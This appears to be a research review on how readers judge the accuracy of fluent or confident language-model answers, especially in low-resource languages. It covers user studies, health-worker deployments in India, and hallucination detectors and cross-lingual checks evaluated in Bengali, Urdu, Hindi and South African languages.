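Fluent but false text does harm only if someone believes it. People decide whether to believe a human speaker partly by how fluently and confidently they speak, and this is often a reliable guide. Experiments suggest that readers judge translation programs and language models in a similar way, but almost all of them used high-resource languages.

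### When a cue supports trust

Fluency is evidence that an answer is true only if true answers are fluent more often than false ones. The same holds for a confident tone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Suppose a listener thinks a statement is as likely to be true as false, and the speaker is fluent in 90% of true statements but only 45% of false ones, perhaps because people hesitate when they guess. (The figures here are illustrative.) If the statement is fluent, the listener should raise the probability that it is true from 50% to 67%. But if the speaker is a language model that is fluent in 95% of its statements, whether true or false, the probability should stay at 50%, because the model's fluency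 doesn't depend on whether the statement is true.

A reader who treats the model like the human speaker will give its fluent statements a 67% chance of being true when only half of them are. The reader also can't use clumsy wording as a warning of error. The human speaker stumbles over 10% of true statements and 55% of false ones, so a clumsy statement should lower the listener's belief to 15%, while one from the model should leave it at 50%.

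When fluency and confidence don't indicate whether an answer is true, readers can rely only on their prior estimate of the model's accuracy, which should match how often the model is right on that subject in that language. Few readers know this figure. If only 20% of a model's answers on a subject are true, a reader who assumes 50% are true will greatly overestimate its accuracy, even if its style doesn't sway them.

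Nobody has measured how often a model's true answers and false answers are fluent in a low-resource language, so the equal rates in the example are an assumption. Equal rates are most plausible in languages such as Hausa, which the strongest models seem to write well.

### Clumsy and misleading translations

Researchers can test directly whether users rely on fluency by using machine translation, because they can vary a text's fluency separately from its accuracy. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, ran a pilot study with 89 people in the United States. Each participant read five machine-translated news passages in English. After each one, they rated their trust in the translation system, then saw a human translation of the passage and rated the system again.

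The first three passages and the last were good translations. The fourth was a good translation for 29 participants, a clumsy one for 32, and a fluent but misleading one for 28. The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, while the misleading one lowered it by only 0.21, which was not a significant change compared with the control group. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to lower trust the most, because readers would discover that it had misled them. Readers rated the misleading passage slightly higher after seeing the human translation (3.11 against 3.00), though the difference could be due to chance.

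The drop was also short-lived. One more good translation brought trust in the system back to its earlier level.

This is weak evidence that people care more about fluency than accuracy. The study used only one passage of each kind, and the clumsy one was so hard to follow that half of the participants who understood every other passage got its comprehension question wrong. It is sensible to distrust a system that produces such text. Martindale and Carpuat also did not check whether readers of the misleading passage realized from the human translation that they had been misled. The groups also differed from the start. Of those who saw the misleading passage, 57% had a positive opinion of machine translation, compared with about a third in the other groups.

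A larger study, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), recruited 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. They read four short messages in Spanish from a fictional woman who had lost something in the museum, each with an English translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she described. Two of the translations contained errors. Some errors were clumsy but harmless, some changed the meaning without affecting the choice, and some pointed to the wrong picture. For example, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters" was translated as "Write letters", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of the correct picture, a decorated floor.

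Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed the clumsy translations but missed the changes in meaning. Those who knew none noticed neither, although English speakers in an earlier check had spotted the clumsy sentences from the English alone. Misleading translations made visitors with little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, but they were no less confident in those choices.

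Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who did not know Spanish relied on bad translations mainly because they could not check them, rather than because they found them convincing. This matters for low-resource languages because knowing more about how models fail would not help readers who have nothing to check an answer against.

After each choice, the researchers told visitors whether they had picked the right picture. Clumsy but harmless errors put visitors off the translator about as much as misleading errors that sent them to the wrong picture. Willingness to use it again averaged 2.81 out of 5 among visitors who saw clumsy errors and 2.90 among those who saw misleading ones, a difference that was not significant.

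### Plain statements count as confident ones

A reader can also judge an answer by how sure it sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people in the United States hard questions about capital cities, each with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". The participants chose whether to use the answer or look it up. They used nearly 90% of the confident answers and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. But they used nearly 90% of the answers that began plainly, with words such as "The answer is".

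Most of what people read from models is plain text that expresses neither certainty nor doubt. With a basic prompt, only about 5% of the answers from the models in that study expressed either. Training on human preferences is probably part of the reason. Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, which scores answers during training so that the language model learns to produce the ones people prefer. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The people whose ratings were used to train it had also chosen hedged texts slightly less often than others.

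### Confident wording on wrong answers in five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) extended this work beyond English. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included five confident and five uncertain example answers to encourage the models to say how sure they were. Crowdworkers then rated GPT-4o's expressions of confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings did the same for the Llama models.

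Rathi and colleagues define the overconfidence rate as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. GPT-4o's rate was 11% in English, 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin. The rate was much higher for the Llama models, reaching 77% for the smaller one in German.

These rates combine how often a model is wrong with whether its confident wording indicates that. The next table separates the two. The first figure in each cell is the share of all answers that were right, and the second is the share of strongly worded answers that were right.

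| Model | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% / 89% | 76% / 84% | 78% / 85% | 77% / 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67% / 64% | 58% / 57% | 34% / 34% | 46% / 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% / 62% | 37% / 37% | 23% / 23% | 31% / 30% |

GPT-4o's confident wording was a weak but real cue. By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that it was about 1.9 times as likely to use strong wording when it was right as when it was wrong in English, and about 1.5 times as likely in Mandarin. For the Llama models, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1 in all four languages in the table. They used strong wording about equally often for right and wrong answers, so a reader would learn almost nothing from their tone.

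The ratios for GPT-4o are rough. The model expressed its confidence as requested in only 29% of English answers and 23% of Mandarin ones, compared with 77% in Japanese and 89% in French. The questions it answered this way may have been easier or harder than the rest, and the first figure in each cell probably covers answers both with and without stated confidence.

The models also varied how confidently they phrased answers by language. In GPT-4o's answers, 42% of expressions of confidence were strong in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin, while in Japanese 59% were weak. This roughly matches linguists' findings that people hedge more in Japanese than in English, and less in German and Mandarin.

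### Why more hedging in Japanese did not protect readers

Rathi and colleagues tested whether Japanese readers are safer than English ones if GPT-4o hedges most of its Japanese answers. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, each with the beginning of an AI's answer, and chose whether to use that answer or look it up. Because each person answered in both languages, differences between the two cannot come from differences between groups of readers.

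The researchers then multiplied two rates to get what they call the overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that readers use

This is the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader uses it anyway. The probabilities can be multiplied here because the participants never saw the answer, so they could not react to whether it was right.

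| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that readers used | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-70B | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

For GPT-4o, the risk was more than 1.5 times as high in Japanese as in English. Strongly worded answers were wrong somewhat more often in Japanese, and readers also relied on more of them. The same bilingual readers relied on Japanese answers more than English ones at every level of expressed confidence.

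Cue validity, or how reliably a cue indicates something, is a good explanation for this. Japanese speakers often end a statement with an expression that translates as "I think", whether or not they have any doubt. Because this hedge accompanies both sure and unsure statements, it is poor evidence of doubt, and listeners are right to discount it. Readers seem to discount a model's hedges in the same way, which cancels at least part of the protection that its additional hedges might have given.

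The overreliance risk does not show whether Japanese readers use more wrong answers in total, because it leaves out how often strong wording occurs. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's marked answers use strong wording, and 7.5% of those are wrong answers that readers use, or 3.1% of all marked answers. In Japanese, at most 41% use strong wording, so the corresponding share of all marked answers is at most 4.8% and could be lower than in English. A total for either language would also have to include the hedged wrong answers that readers use. The conclusion that hedging failed to protect Japanese readers therefore depends mainly on their greater reliance on hedged answers.

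In practice, people also see the answer and may recognise it as absurd. The models were tested on school and professional questions, while readers judged geography trivia chosen to be too hard for them.

All five languages are well-resourced, and Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of the reader study because the models produced too few weak expressions in it. Nobody has measured how often readers of Yorùbá rely on confident answers. If they did so as often as the bilinguals did in English, and a model's confident wording carried no information about accuracy, the risk on questions like the Nigerian statistics would be about 59%, since models answered only 11% of those correctly.

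### What readers learn from feedback

People can learn how far to trust a model's wording if they find out which answers were right. In another part of the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants played 50 rounds of the capital-city game and saw the result of each decision. They gained a point for using a right answer and lost one for using a wrong answer. When every right answer was worded confidently and every wrong one was hedged, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time.

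For another group, the AI gave five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. These participants decided correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, even though the AI's wording was completely reliable in those later rounds. When the AI instead hedged five right answers, participants did worse at first (66%) but recovered fully (98%). Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth, but the difference suggests that early overconfidence lastingly harms users' judgement.

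*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that when participants learned the right answers, they adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. But they showed no "truth advantage", which means that right advice did not persuade them more than wrong advice just because it was right. They may therefore have depended on the feedback and missed any signs of error in the text itself.

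Outside a laboratory, such feedback is rare, and it is probably rarest in low-resource languages, which have so little text to search.

In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants with access to AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. They were more confident than people without the advice, and when they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions but got fewer right. Payment made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still said they didn't know far less often than people without the AI.

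### Health workers and farmers

Research on users in poorer regions comes closest to the question of low-resource languages. The most direct evidence on wrong answers comes from *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, for which Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) interviewed 61 community health workers in Hindi in rural Rajasthan, India. These workers, known as ASHAs, are local women, mostly with a secondary education, who advise families on pregnancy, vaccination and child health. Each saw four prepared chatbot replies, half of them wrong, to questions from her own field of work and said whether she would follow the advice.

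On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, the workers followed 85% of the correct advice and 59% of the wrong advice. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family refuses a hospital birth, they followed 62% of the wrong advice. Their knowledge helped, but they still followed most of the wrong advice.

The chatbot's voice affected whether health workers followed its advice more than the difficulty of the question did. One version attributed the advice to a fellow health worker by name or workplace, and another to the state health department. Wadhwa and colleagues' percentages imply that workers followed 34 of 36 wrong replies in the colleague's voice and 2 of 25 in the department's, while following most of the correct replies in both. The researchers had used each voice for both right and wrong advice, so the voice did not indicate whether a reply was correct. One worker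 accepted a false rule about a missed vaccine because the chatbot said a colleague had advised it, and she assumed that the guidance had changed.

Workers said that the official tone made them slow down and compare the advice with their training. This conflicts with the idea that an authoritative style always increases reliance. However, the numbers are small, and the questions were not perfectly balanced between the versions. All the replies were also written in good Hindi, so the study cannot show how fluency affects reliance.

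*ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot that 20 health workers in the same state used for 107 days. They began by asking it questions they already knew the answers to. When it answered correctly, they gradually stopped checking its other answers. It replied "I don't know" to 16% of their health questions, which the workers said made them trust it more.

Testing a chatbot on familiar questions is sensible, but good answers to them are weaker evidence that it will be right about the obscure questions for which a health worker needs help. The facts she already knows are likely to be well documented, and a model is most likely to get those right. In this case, doctors had vetted the chatbot and the workers found few apparent errors, so the deployment could not show how they would respond to frequent errors. The workers were warned in training before the deployment that the chatbot could be wrong,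 but some still relied on it without checking.

*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), another study of Indian health workers, also cites earlier findings that these workers may defer to AI output even when it is wrong.

The evidence on farmers concerns their use of advisory services rather than errors in the advice. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a system that combines soil sensors with a WhatsApp chatbot. It reports that farmers largely stopped looking at a dashboard of sensor readings by the second week but wrote to the chatbot nearly every day. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) found that familiar channels such as WhatsApp encouraged regular use, while telephone lines were needed to reach many women and older people. It also describes minority languages as difficult to support. Daily use shows that farmers find a service convenient, but they could use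 it just as often without noticing bad advice.

Hindi and Urdu are not usually ranked as low-resource languages. Sixteen of the 18 health workers interviewed about ASHABot also knew Mewari, a regional language with far less text, but they used the chatbot in Hindi. None of these studies compares how people respond to true and false answers in a low-resource language, or varies the fluency of those answers. The claim that fluent text leads speakers of such languages to believe more falsehoods is therefore plausible but untested.

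### Whether trust learned in English carries over

Many speakers of low-resource languages also use English or another high-resource language, and may form their opinion of a model from its answers in that language. Someone who has found that 80% of a model's English answers are right might expect the same accuracy in Igbo. If the Igbo answers are equally fluent, the user has no reason to revise that expectation based on their style.

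Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, tested whether experience with an AI writing assistant in one language affects its use in another. They had 32 bilingual writers write charity advertisements in English and Spanish with help from a small Llama model. Half of the writers started in each language. Those who started in Spanish used the assistant less when they switched to English, even though the model performs better in English. The evidence that starting in English increased later use in Spanish was weaker.

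People therefore seem to judge an assistant as a whole, not separately in each language. If this extends to factual questions, good experience in English would make readers trust the model too much in a language where it is less accurate, and bad experience in that language would make them trust it too little in English. But the sample was small, both languages have plenty of training text, and the participants were writing persuasive prose, where accuracy mattered little. Biswas and colleagues point out that a larger difference in quality between two languages might make it easier for users to judge the assistant separately in each.

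### Errors about a reader's own region

Readers may be harder to mislead about the places where they live. For example, a Hausa speaker who has eaten the millet dish DAHU would not believe a text that called it an organisation for looking after animals, however good the text's grammar was.

Some evidence supports this reply. The museum visitors who knew Spanish well caught the errors that others missed. The health workers in Rajasthan followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, and the more experienced workers tended to be more sceptical of wrong advice, though that difference was not significant.

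People mostly ask about things they don't know, so local knowledge may not help them spot a wrong answer. A person who asks what DAHU is may never have eaten it, and someone who lives in Nigeria may not know the national fertility rate. Local knowledge can also be wrong. One ASHABot user rejected two correct answers because they contradicted what she believed. One of those answers was about when to take iron tablets, and her supervisor agreed with her mistaken belief.

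Readers who recognise occasional errors might become more cautious about the model's other answers. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are wrong and a reader knows enough to check one answer in five. Each answer then has a 6% chance of containing an error that the reader will notice. The reader has a 46% chance of noticing at least one error in ten answers and a 95% chance in fifty, so regular users would probably find out that the model makes mistakes, while occasional users might not. These illustrative figures assume that the model is wrong equally often on topics the reader knows and topics they don't. It is probably wrong less often on topics they know, which would delay the discovery.

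Noticing errors does not always reduce trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. About two thirds of the ChatGPT users said they had come across hallucinations, and most of those users had recognised the hallucinations by the poor quality of the content. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who reported no change had been cautious from the start, and others adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter and 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right.

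## Signals that could replace fluency

Software might help readers who can't tell true answers from false ones by their style. Recalibration can make a model's confidence scores match its accuracy on average, but it doesn't identify which answers are false, so researchers have looked for signals that do. A model's internal computations may differ between when it recalls an answer and when it fabricates one, even if both answers read equally well. Another possible signal is whether its answers change between attempts or languages.

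### Three detectors for the same answers

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta and colleagues tested whether detectors fail in the same languages as the models they monitor. They built a question set called mTREx from three kinds of Wikipedia facts: a place's capital, country and official language. They used GPT-4o-mini to translate about 2,500 English questions of each kind into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, then checked 600 translations and found about 90% correct. They added multiple-choice exam questions in science and the humanities, which were not available in Urdu.

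Two Mistral and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered the questions. When asked for the capital of Irion County, the largest Llama model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but it answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

One detector is a small classifier that uses the numbers in the model's last layer as the model produces the first token of an answer. It was trained on 80% of the answers, each labelled right or wrong, and tested on the rest.

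SelfCheckGPT needs only the model's answers. It compares the model's most probable answer with 20 others drawn with more randomness, and estimates how likely the words of the main answer are, given the words in the samples. The score is

score = 1 − exp(−NLL)

where NLL is the average negative logarithm of those likelihoods. If the same words recur in every sample, the NLL and the score are close to 0. If they hardly occur, the score approaches 1. (Datta and colleagues describe a high score as a sign of consistency, but the formula gives the opposite.)

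Semantic entropy also uses 20 samples but compares their meanings. A second program groups answers that mean the same, so "Mertzon" and "The capital is Mertzon" count as one. If P(k) is the total probability of the answers in group k, then

entropy = −Σ P(k) × log P(k)

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same and grows as they spread over more groups.

### Detection falls less than accuracy, but not on exams

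The table gives averages over the four models for two of the five question sets. AUROC measures how well a detector separates right answers from wrong ones.

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, accuracy | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Capitals, classifier AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Capitals, SelfCheckGPT AUROC | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
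| Humanities exams, accuracy | 66% | 56% | 46% | 42% | – |
| Humanities exams, classifier AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | – |
| Humanities exams, SelfCheckGPT AUROC | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 | – |

On all three kinds of factual question, accuracy in Bengali and Urdu was less than half its level in English. The classifier's AUROC fell much less, and on questions about official languages it was slightly higher in Urdu (0.86) than in English (0.83). On questions about capitals, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell by 10 points in Bengali and 12 in Urdu, about twice the classifier's drop in Bengali.

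Percentage losses in AUROC understate how much the detectors degrade, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. In Urdu, the classifier's AUROC on capitals is 11% lower than in English, but its margin over guessing is 31% smaller (0.20, compared with 0.29). That 31% loss is still less than half the 66% loss in accuracy.

The advantage disappears on the exams. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and the models' margin over guessing in the humanities fell from 41 points in English to 17 in Bengali. The classifier's margin fell from 0.29 to 0.12. Both margins shrank by 59%. The good result therefore holds for short factual answers but not for every kind of question.

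Marking errors also exaggerate the loss of accuracy on questions about capital cities. The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained the exact text of the reference answer. In a sample of 50 answers per language, this rule gave the same result as a human judge 90% of the time in English and 80% to 82% in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Most of the mismatches outside English were right answers marked wrong because their spelling differed from the reference.

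Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is more stable because a detector chooses between two outcomes, whereas a model chooses its next token from a large vocabulary. As evidence, they show that the model's choices are much more spread out in Urdu, while the detector's are not. But a detector can be equally decisive in two languages and still be wrong more often in one. The detector may also have learned which kinds of place a model tends to get wrong, which would help with further questions about places but not with other subjects.

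### A ratio that depends on very small differences

To compare the two losses, Datta and colleagues define what they call the task performance to hallucination ratio:

TPHR = log₁₀ ( |accuracy in English − accuracy in L| / |AUROC in English − AUROC in L| )

Here L is the other language and both differences are in points. A value of 0 means accuracy and detection changed equally, and a value of 1 means accuracy changed ten times as much as detection.

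The ratio becomes unstable when detection performance hardly changes. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on capitals in Bengali, accuracy fell by 51 points and the classifier's AUROC rose by 1, which gives a TPHR of 1.71. Retraining the classifier on different random data splits gave standard errors of about 2 points, so a 1-point change is noise. A 4-point change would have given a TPHR of 1.11. If AUROC does not change, the ratio is undefined, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a robust detector.

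Averaging across models can make that reading wrong. On official languages in Hindi, the classifier's AUROC changed by −6, −4, +4 and +6 points in the four models. The average change is zero, which would suggest stability, but detection was not stable in any of them. The ratio also does not show whether detection got better or worse. The AUROC values themselves are more informative.

### English training does not carry over

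A developer with no labelled answers in Urdu might train a classifier on English answers and hope it works in Urdu too. Datta and colleagues tried this with a version of the classifier that uses the model's attention scores, the numbers that determine how much the processing of each token depends on the other tokens. These are its average AUROC values on capitals.

| Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
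|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| The language itself | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

When trained only on English, the classifier did little better than guessing in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Adding answers in those languages to the training data restored nearly all of its performance.

The researchers explain this with a simplified case in which the internal state is a single number. Suppose that in English the number is near −5 for false answers and near 5 for true ones, while in Urdu it is near 10 for false answers and near −10 for true ones. In both languages, a threshold at zero separates true answers from false ones. But the English rule, "above zero is true", would misclassify every Urdu answer.

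The repair required about 2,000 labelled answers per language. Datta and colleagues could translate their questions from English, but detecting errors about local matters requires local questions with known answers, and these are scarce in the languages where models do worst.

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, found that how well hallucination detectors transfer from English to Arabic depends heavily on the model. They trained detectors on English answers to 597 questions about common misconceptions and tested them on Arabic answers. The AUROC was 0.78 for Phi-4-mini, the same as with Arabic training, and 0.73 for Aya, compared with 0.76 with Arabic training. But it was 0.51 for ALLaM and 0.43 for SILMA, two models built mainly for Arabic.

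Alansari and colleagues rescaled their detector's internal measurements separately in each language, a step the detector above lacked. This requires Arabic answers but no labels. Rescaling can correct for values that are higher overall in one language, but not for a reversal like the one in the Urdu example. SILMA's score below 0.5 may indicate such a reversal. Arabic also has far more text than Bengali, so easy transfer to Arabic in some models is weak evidence that detectors transfer easily to low-resource languages.

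### Models as judges of finished text

Another approach is to show a model a statement and ask whether it is true. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) did this in English and four South African languages. Ralethe and Buys took facts from the South African government's website on public services and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make a false version of each by changing one date, name, number or place. For example, it changed the deadline for claiming unemployment insurance from six months to two years. Each language had 1,750 true statements and 1,750 altered ones.

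Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters labelled the statements without supporting text. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged statements that are false with the share of false statements that the model flags.

| Model | English | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Sesotho | Sepedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 86% | 78% | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| Aya-101 | 78% | 73% | 70% | 69% | 67% |
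| T0++ | 76% | 68% | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | 72% | 59% | 55% | 53% | 51% |

The models' average score is about 9 points lower in isiXhosa than in English, and 16 points lower in Sepedi. Half the statements are false, so a program that flagged every statement as false would score 67%, which is higher than the models' averages in isiZulu, Sesotho and Sepedi.

In most of the additional errors, the models accepted a false statement. They missed 22% of the planted errors they had caught in English, but wrongly flagged only 5% of the true statements they had accepted in English. Models seem to accept a sentence by default when they understand it poorly, and accepting a false statement is more dangerous for a reader than flagging a true one.

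Giving the models up to five relevant facts from a knowledge base raised Gemma's score from 71% to 85% in Sepedi and from 86% to 91% in English. Judging by the published scores, the gap with English roughly halved across all the models. Ralethe and Buys describe this as a best case, since a real search would often return the wrong facts or none.

Some of the planted errors may be true statements. In one example, a statement that the social security agency's offices in Pretoria process grant applications was changed to refer to its offices in Durban, which presumably process them too. Native speakers checked 500 statement pairs per language and approved most of them. The errors in this kind of benchmark are also simpler than the ones models make on their own.

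In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers and dialogue summaries in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. Fourteen models had to classify each error as involving a name, a relation between things or an entirely invented statement. All of them did worst in Hindi, scoring 7 to 9 points lower than in English. GPT-4o scored highest, with 89% in English and 81% in Hindi on answers, and 80% and 72% on summaries. Abdaljalil and colleagues had also used GPT-4o to plant errors, which may have given it an advantage.

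This test gave the models both the original text and the altered one, so they could find the error by comparing the two, without any knowledge of the facts. The lower scores in Hindi therefore reflect trouble with reading Hindi or applying the categories, and are weak evidence of whether a model would detect its own hallucinations.

*Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to judge text from outside without asking a model whether the text is true. A model specialised in one language should assign a lower probability to a false statement about its own area than other models do, so the method compares the probabilities that different models assign to each part of a text. Across 14 languages, the passages it flagged overlapped with those that people had marked by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Catalan scored higher than most, at 0.38. The method needs no training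 data, but it does need a specialised model, which many low-resource languages lack.

### A verdict can be wrong where the internal state is right

Detection looks fairly robust in Bengali and poor in Sepedi, but the two results come from tests of different abilities. The Bengali result comes from a classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect traces of uncertainty, which a model's internal state may carry when it makes up an answer such as the name of a capital. In the Sepedi test, a model has to recognise a false sentence that another model wrote. It can only compare the sentence with what it learned in training, and it then has to put its verdict into words, usually without having been trained for the task.

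*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages. It compared each model's answer, "true" or "false", with the output of a linear probe on the same claims. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in Arabic, the answers had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while the probe had an AUROC of 0.87.

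Averaged over the models, the verdict's AUROC was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, while the probe's was 0.935 and 0.910. A little more than half of the verdict's gap between languages was therefore present in the internal state, and the rest arose when the model turned that state into a verdict.

The probe was trained on labelled examples and the verdict was not, so the comparison favours the probe. But Ahmad and colleagues also improved the verdict. They used 750 translated claims to find a shift and rotation that aligned the model's internal state in each language with the English one. They needed truth labels only to choose which layers to adjust. The small Llama model's Arabic verdict score then rose from 0.52 to 0.84, which confirms that the model held information it was not using. In DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, the same correction raised the Arabic score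 only from 0.64 to 0.66.

All eight languages have plenty of text, and neither this study nor the one on Bengali and Urdu tested an internal classifier in a language with as little text as Sepedi. Users of commercial assistants also could not run such a classifier.

### Recovering facts through another language

A user can, however, ask the same question in several languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin et al., 2026) tested whether this recovers facts that a model has learned but fails to recall. The instructions, always written in the language of the original question, told the model to translate the question into another language, answer it there and translate the answer back. The model had no access to outside sources.

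The table shows accuracy on CLIKE, a set of general facts in 13 languages. The average covers all questions.

| Method | All languages | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55% | 67% | 44% |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 62% | 73% | 45% |
| Reasoning in English | 66% | 67% | 61% |
| Model considers the fact's origin and chooses a language | 70% | 76% | 65% |
| The same 13 times, most common answer | 75% | 78% | 69% |

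The gap between English and Bengali shrank from 22 points to 9. More computation alone does not explain the gain, because reasoning 13 times in the question's own language and taking the most common answer gave only 61%.

The method also helped with facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. Letting the model choose a language raised accuracy to 53%, about 15 percentage points higher than answering directly. Directing the model to the article's language gave 51%, so the method did not require knowing which language that was.

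Picking the right answer from the candidates is harder than producing it. When the model answered each CLIKE question through all 13 languages, at least one answer was right for 86% of questions, but the most common answer was right for only 72%. Some of the 86% must be lucky guesses, since 13 attempts in a single language included a right answer 76% of the time.

### Why agreement is not proof

Agreement across languages does not confirm a model's answer. For facts from a single Wikipedia, Diskind and colleagues improved on direct answers by 16.0 points when the selection step also considered minority answers, and by 15.3 points when it took a majority vote. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that a model may get a local fact right in only one or two languages and give the same wrong answer in the others.

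Their consistency results support the same conclusion. Asking through all 13 languages raised agreement between answers in different languages by 6 points more than the rise in accuracy could explain. Two right answers to such a question agree, and a right answer disagrees with a wrong one, so the extra agreement must come almost entirely from pairs of wrong answers.

How much agreement proves depends on how often the model knows the fact. Let k be the share of questions whose answer it knows, a the chance that its answers in two languages agree when it knows, and b the chance that they agree when it doesn't. If it always answers correctly when it knows and the answers agree,

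P(right | agree) = k × a / [k × a + (1 − k) × b]

Suppose a model's answers in two languages match on 90% of the questions it can answer correctly and 40% of those it can't. On a well-documented subject where the model can answer 80% of questions correctly, matching answers are right 90% of the time. On a subject where it can answer only 20%, they are right 36% of the time. If it can't answer any, matching answers are always wrong, however many languages the user tries.

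These figures are illustrative, but models came close to the last case on Nigeria's 2024 health survey and on some of the exam questions from Ghana and Nigeria. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy have the same weakness within one language, because a model that repeats the same false answer looks consistent.

Disagreement between a model's answers in different languages is a more useful signal than fluency. If a question has one right answer and a model gives different answers in Hausa and English, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to check further. Feedback in related languages improves a model's decisions about when to abstain for a similar reason.

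### Passing doubtful questions to a larger model

Companies can also use low confidence to decide which questions to send to a more expensive model. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, 2026) tested this in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. They paired small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with larger ones of 3 to 4 billion from the same families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. They measured the small model's confidence as the difference in probability between its two most probable options, and sent the half of the questions with the smallest difference to the larger model.

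Compared with choosing questions at random, this raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.6 points on sorting texts by topic and by 1.4 to 4.7 points on answering questions about a passage. On exam questions that require knowledge and reasoning, it made no clear difference in two of the three families and added 1.1 points in the third.

Confidence failed as a signal on the exam questions because the small models were often confident and wrong. Even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, 63% to 86% were wrong. Low confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 for identifying errors that the larger model would correct, compared with 0.61 on reading and 0.71 on topics. The benefit of using the larger models was also limited, since both models in a pair were wrong on about two thirds of the exam questions.

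Using a single confidence ranking for all four languages also sent a larger share of questions to the larger model in some languages than in others. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of task and model family, with half of all questions sent to the larger model. "Equal shares" means that half of the questions in each language were sent.

| Language | Share passed on | Accuracy, single ranking | Accuracy, equal shares |
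|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bengali | 53% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 51% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

On average, English speakers lost about 1.4 points, while the other three groups gained about half a point or less. However, Hossen and colleagues found no fixed pattern, with English receiving the least help in five of the nine combinations, Bengali in three and Urdu in one. Where Bengali received the least help, the small model was more confident in Bengali than in English, although it was generally less accurate in Bengali.

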